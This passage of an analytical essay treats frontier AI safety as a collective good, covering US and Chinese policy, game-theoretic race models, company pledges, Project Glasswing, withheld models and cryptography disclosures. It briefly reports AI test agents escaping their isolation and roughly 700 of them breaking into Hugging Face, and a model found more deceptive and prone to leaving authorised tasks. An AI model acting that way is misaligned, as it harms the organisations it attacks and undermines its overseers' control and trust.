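Trump's statements in November 2026 suggest that he would accept some safeguards at home. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", but worried that regulation would drop the United States to "a deep second position" when China, he said, had none. China has in fact required companies to assess the security of many public AI services since 2023, although its rules mostly concern the political content of the systems' output.

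Ten days later, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's headline refers to "robust regulations". Only the first version would leave room for strict national rules.

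Trump treats keeping the lead over China as the limit on safety measures. He would accept a measure that costs 100 and leaves the lead intact, but would probably reject one that also gives up 150 in advantage. An agreement that also bound China could prevent that loss, but he has ruled out global regulation, the most obvious form for such an agreement.

### What China offers

At the same summit, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Chinese officials say it would coordinate rules and help developing countries share in the technology.

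China gives up less by making these offers than the United States would. Rules that slow every developer do the most harm to the leader, so a follower can support them and expect to lose little or even gain. Xi's support for cooperation is therefore weak evidence that China would accept losses for the sake of safety. Admitting foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres would be much stronger evidence, as would holding back a model that Chinese companies could profitably release.

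Chinese companies already supply highly capable models that anyone can download, which the leading American companies mostly do not. Chatham House notes that some countries prefer these models to American technology. Poorer countries get a tool that no foreign government can switch off, as Washington briefly did with Anthropic's models, but so do criminals. The Chinese companies have their own reasons to publish, since free models attract users and weaken American competitors.

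### Who benefits from each act?

| Act | Main beneficiaries | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| US research on controlling AI | Every developer, if the results are public | Good for all |
| US clearinghouse for software flaws | Users of the repaired software, at home and abroad | Good for all |
| US export programme | Countries that buy, and American companies | Good for allies only |
| Early access for trusted partners | At first, American companies and agencies | Advantage for the leader |
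| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Mainly the United States | Advantage for the leader |
| US chip controls | The United States, and allies that fear China | Advantage for the leader |
| China's open-weight models | Users everywhere, at some risk to everyone | Good for all, but also a danger |
| China's proposed AI organisation | Countries that join, and China | Good for partners |

The withdrawal is the hardest case to classify. Anthropic took the models away from everyone, which briefly made foreign hospitals and banks safer from anyone who might have misused the models. But this protection was a side effect of a rule against foreign users, and the withdrawal also deprived foreign defenders of a useful tool. Anthropic could have kept the models available to Americans if it had been able to separate American users from everyone else.

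Like a NATO member's army, the clearinghouse produces national and common benefits together. Its stated purpose is "America First" cybersecurity, but repairing a browser also protects its users in other countries. Other countries benefit less if officials repair American systems first and tell others late, because attackers can study a published repair to learn about the flaw.

Neither of the two American goods that benefit everyone requires the United States to give up much of its lead, which is what Olson's condition predicts. None of these acts shows the government accepting a long delay in American AI development mainly to protect foreigners.

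### Can the safety institutes act without the United States?

If no single state will pay, several may pay together. Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for AI safety in November 2023, and a year later ten members launched an international network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany has since decided to create its own institute. LawAI, a research organisation, explains that the institutes' founding statement, signed in Seoul, gives them a fairly narrow role in research, testing and guidance.

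The network mainly supplies shared testing methods, which are close to a best-shot good. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of one of Meta's open-weight models, partly to learn how institutes in different countries could get comparable results. The members can publish such methods for everyone at modest cost, but they have no shared power to stop a model's release.

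Whether the network is a k-group depends on how much it needs its largest member. Suppose a testing programme costs 60 and is worth 40 to the United States, 15 to Britain and 5 to each of the other eight members. The United States would not pay for it alone, but it would gain by sharing the cost with Britain and two others. Without the United States, the other nine would not fund the programme, because it is worth only 55 to them combined. If the cost fell to 50, they could fund it on their own.

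Access to models is probably a bigger problem than money. A wealthy country or the European Union could pay for a testing programme, but it cannot test an unreleased American model unless the developer provides it and the US government does not object. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. Heinkelmann-Wild's study of American withdrawals found that institutions were much less likely to survive when the United States was essential to their purpose, which suggests that a testing programme would also struggle without American support.

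China is outside the network, so the network's members have no regular access to the strongest Chinese models before release. They can download open-weight models afterwards, but by then everyone else can too. Members could also lose regular pre-release access to American models. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that nobody outside the American framework knows whether it prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments, because the framework is secret.

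## Would a leading AI company pay for safety that protects others?

Olson's condition is usually harder for a company to meet than for a state, because a company bears less of the harm from a disaster and keeps more of the reward for leading. Suppose a disaster would cost the world $10 trillion and bankrupt the $500 billion company that caused it. A $1 billion safeguard would make the disaster one percentage point less likely. The safeguard is worth $100 billion to the world but only $5 billion to the company's owners, who can lose no more than their shares are worth. The owners would still pay for it, because it is worth more to them than it costs.

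Suppose the safeguard also delays the company's next model and lowers its chance of winning a $1 trillion market by two percentage points. The delay costs the company another $20 billion on average, so the company doesn't adopt the safeguard. The United States would bear about a quarter of the world's loss, which makes the safeguard worth $25 billion to the country. The country would also lose little from the delay if another American company won the market.

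### What could raise a company's stake?

A law that made the company pay for all the damage would not change its decision in this example, because the disaster would bankrupt it anyway. Liability matters more for harm that a company could survive. If a safeguard costs $50 million and prevents an expected $100 million of damage to hospitals, a company that would have to compensate the hospitals has good reason to buy it.

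The courts may soon test this. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

A California law, SB 53, also exposes OpenAI to penalties if it breaks its own published safety framework. A company can reduce that risk by promising less. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, complains that the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with the law is weaker than its older one. The older framework commits the company to working with outside testers, while under the new one the company "may solicit and obtain input".

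Customers and regulators can make safety profitable too, although *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that fierce competition may distort companies' calculations. Strict regulation after a disaster would hurt careful companies along with the one that caused it. Avoiding such a disaster is therefore a collective good for the industry, and the company with the most sales has the most to lose.

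The motives of founders and directors could matter more than any of these. If the directors in the example cared about the whole world's loss, the safeguard would be worth $100 billion to them and they would accept the delay. OpenAI's directors have a duty of roughly this kind. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required its directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security matters. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity.

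A committee of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no resistance. But Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board, so the committee's independence is limited.

Good motives can also make a race worse. Founders who think their rivals are careless may conclude that the safest course is to win.

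### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c − s* wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

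A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company that would go out of business if it lost the race has a higher *e* than one that could still do well in second place.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when

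*s* = μ/(*en*),

or teams choose full safety if this exceeds 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams choose 0.2.

When every team's capability is public, the leader can work out how safe it can be without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, for a payoff of less than 0.2. If the second team lets the leader win, its payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

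The formulas give these results when μ is 1.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Every team knows all of them | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The risk falls as μ rises, because a team then gains less of an advantage by taking fewer precautions. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A weak team that learns it is weak, or a leader that learns it has a close rival, has a reason to take fewer precautions.

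*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) qualifies this result for races between states. Rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive, where a small lead makes victory much more likely. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, even the smallest lead in the final score guarantees victory.

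### Does a larger lead buy more safety?

In the public-information version of that model, doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety level until it reaches the maximum. The calculation leaves out what a trailing team might do. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another study of states, considers a laggard that can use a risky technology before anyone has made it safe. If the laggard is very hostile and not far behind, it may do so, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A weaker or less hostile laggard waits, so the leader's advantage is less dangerous.

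A company can also lose its lead by being careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can race, slow down or stop at any time. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and the danger grows as the leading company's capability moves further beyond what that research can handle. If safety research is not far behind, the leader may pause and let its rival catch up, after which both advance at a safe pace. If safety research is far behind, the leader keeps racing, because a pause would cost it too much profit while the danger continued. A wider gap between the companies can make pausing less attractive, because the leader would give up a larger advantage.

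Let α be the rate at which a company's profit rises with its own capability, β the rate at which it falls as its rival's capability rises, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Two equally capable companies can keep to a safe pace indefinitely only if the hazard from racing is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α, each would rather slow down for a while even if its rival always races. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is between the two limits, the companies could settle into either racing or restraint, depending on what each expects of the other.

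Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build up a larger hidden lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and his co-authors reached a seemingly opposite result using a model in which teams choose once and can use information only to compete. Companies that watch one another over time can also use information to catch a rival that breaks an agreement.

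In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them one and a half steps but raised their risk of a setback. The researchers had planned to test whether the maximum risk and the players' attitudes to risk predicted unsafe choices, but neither was a significant predictor.

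Players who fell behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often, but the analysis was exploratory and the effect was statistically significant in only one of its two fullest versions. An opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round predicted unsafe choices more reliably. Setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment provides evidence about competitive pressure but little about willingness to protect others.

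### What can one company achieve by slowing down?

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that companies may race even when they expect to lose from it. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of a disaster in which each of five companies loses 100, and that no single company can change this chance by staying out. A company that stays out expects to lose 60. If it joins, it also has a one-in-five chance of winning a prize worth 200 if there is no disaster, which is worth 16 on average. This reduces its expected loss to 44, so it joins even though it would prefer that nobody raced.

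In one model, a company that can convincingly commit to going slowly leads its rivals to slow down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much that might help. In its main example, three companies race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists.

| | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 28 months | 53% |
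| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies follow the best common rule | 69 months | 6% |

If only one of the three adopted the common rule's pace, the others would cut the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as if all three followed the rule.

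Gan also calculated how much an extra month must reduce the race's risk before a company accepts the delay. His measure is cumulative hazard, the sum of the risk in each month. Under a common rule, a month is worth waiting if it cuts the hazard by 0.25 points, enough to cover the cost of receiving profits later. A racing company ignores its two rivals' losses, which triples that figure to 0.75. The chance of losing the prize adds another 7.5 points, so the company waits only if the month cuts the hazard by at least about 8.3 points.

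These numbers illustrate a mechanism but are poor forecasts. The 75 per cent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on research. The common rule cuts that share to 0.06 per cent, but the calculation leaves out what customers would lose. When he assumed a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, a common rule still reduced it to about 4 per cent.

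### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

How much one team's departure would help depends on who remains. In Armstrong's model, if five hostile teams are competing with public information, losing one lowers the chance of disaster only from 83 to 80 per cent. In Gan's model, going from three companies to two lowers it from 75 to 53 per cent.

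The promise is still in OpenAI's charter, which the restructured company must publish under its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out new principles in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI whether it remains committed to the promise and how it would carry it out.

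The charter names nobody outside OpenAI to judge whether a rival is careful enough or close enough to success. OpenAI has given up nothing for its promise so far, and its rivals would be unwise to count on the promise.

### Who gained from Project Glasswing?

Anthropic made a more immediate sacrifice in April 2026, when it limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations for defensive use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and reports that more than 40 other organisations also got access. The company offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

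The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck. Each repair protects everyone who installs it, including people who have never heard of Anthropic. The protection therefore resembles a weakest-link good, because it depends partly on the slowest maintainers and users.

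Organisations outside the programme could not use the model to check their own systems. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in June. In October the company opened a wider scheme with three levels of access for security professionals. A small hospital running its own old software gained less than a bank whose engineers could search for flaws themselves.

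The programme probably cost Anthropic well below $104 million, since free use costs a supplier less than the list price. Anthropic also gave up sales to the public for about two months, until it released a model of the same class with safeguards. In return, it gained goodwill and experience with large customers, who would later pay $25 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. It also avoided the blame it would have faced if criminals had used Mythos for attacks. These private benefits may have been enough to justify the programme, which makes it a good example of a leader supplying a collective good for partly selfish reasons.

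### Delayed models and outside evaluators

OpenAI has also held models back. In August 2026, as its Astra model approached the level of hacking ability it classes as critical, the company paused some of its training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then planned a broad release, with the strongest cyber capabilities at first available only to trusted testers. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI broke its promise to update its safety framework before any model reached the critical level.

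On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that Astra was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was short. But in Gan's model, even a month's delay lowers the chance that one of three evenly matched companies wins the prize from 33.3 to 31.7 per cent, a loss of $16 billion if the prize were $1 trillion. The delay protected outsiders, but it also spared OpenAI's customers an agent that might have deceived them. Even a company that cared only about sales would have some reason to shelve such a product.

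Giving outside evaluators access has a less obvious commercial benefit. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. These agreements let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

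These arrangements cost little money, but they expose a company to embarrassment. They could also make restraint easier to sustain, since rivals and governments would learn sooner what each company has built. The public benefits only from what the evaluators can publish, and neither company said that the evaluators could stop a release.

### The weaknesses in encryption

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected systems in use. Publishing the attacks therefore put few people at risk and warned designers before anyone relied on HAWK.

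The next discovery was harder to handle. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Both companies brought forward to the first half of 2027 their own move to newer American standards, which the weaknesses do not affect.

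Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The British agency also saw no immediate threat. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the NSA. In their joint statement, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

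Everyone who relies on encryption benefits if the warning gets systems replaced before criminals discover the same weaknesses. The companies gave up the credit for publishing a major result, at least for now, but little revenue. However, secrecy puts others at risk. Only a few governments were informed, and a bank elsewhere cannot tell which of its systems are exposed. The NSA also collects foreign intelligence, so it could exploit the weaknesses in the meantime, although there is no evidence that it has.

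Secrecy may not last long either. If two companies found weaknesses independently, a third could too. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

### Models that companies keep for themselves

A company that withholds a model from the public, apparently out of restraint, keeps much of the benefit if it still uses the model internally. The model can write code and speed up research on its successor while competitors have no access to it. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be safely released. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements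 could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

The Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's point because it began inside OpenAI during a test. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 joined the attack. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner. OpenAI would have gained from a successful test, while another company suffered the break-in.

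Internal use of AI models is the clearest case of a company taking a private benefit while others share the risk. OpenAI's older safety framework covers models it uses internally, but its newer one, which carries legal penalties, mostly covers models it releases.

### Money and staff

Both companies want to sell shares to the public, so they have reasons to look safe as well as profitable. But a company with public shareholders may find it harder to turn down revenue for the sake of outsiders, unless its founders or a nonprofit keep control.

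Safety work also uses computing power that a company could otherwise use for research or sell to customers. OpenAI once promised 20 per cent of its computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. eWeek's *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI’s Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore* cites an investigation by The New Yorker, which found that the team reportedly got far less and that OpenAI dissolved it before it finished its work.

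Employees who care about safety can press a company to be more careful by threatening to leave, since their skills are scarce. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Resignations can draw public attention to a problem, but they also leave fewer people inside to argue for caution.

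In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

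Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the evidence. But the three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, the company may hear less from the employees most willing to take harm to people outside the company into account.

### Could the companies share the cost?

If each company would slow down only when its rivals did, a common rule could make all of them better off. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. UChicago Harris (2026), explaining the work of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, points out that such calls may be self-interested, since a common rule relieves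 each company of the pressure to keep up. A leader may also welcome rules that protect its position from newcomers.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of AI development.

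Gan expects the accord to reduce risk only as far as it improves safety work. In his model, raising the share of computing power that goes to safety research from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent. Some of the benefit disappears because the companies respond by racing faster. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would fall to 4 per cent.

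A binding rule on speed would need inspectors who could see unreleased models, or a company could break it in secret. It would also need to satisfy competition law, under which agreements between rivals to restrict what they produce are generally suspect. American guidance leaves some room for joint safety standards, but six competitors that agreed among themselves to slow down would take a legal risk that a government could remove.
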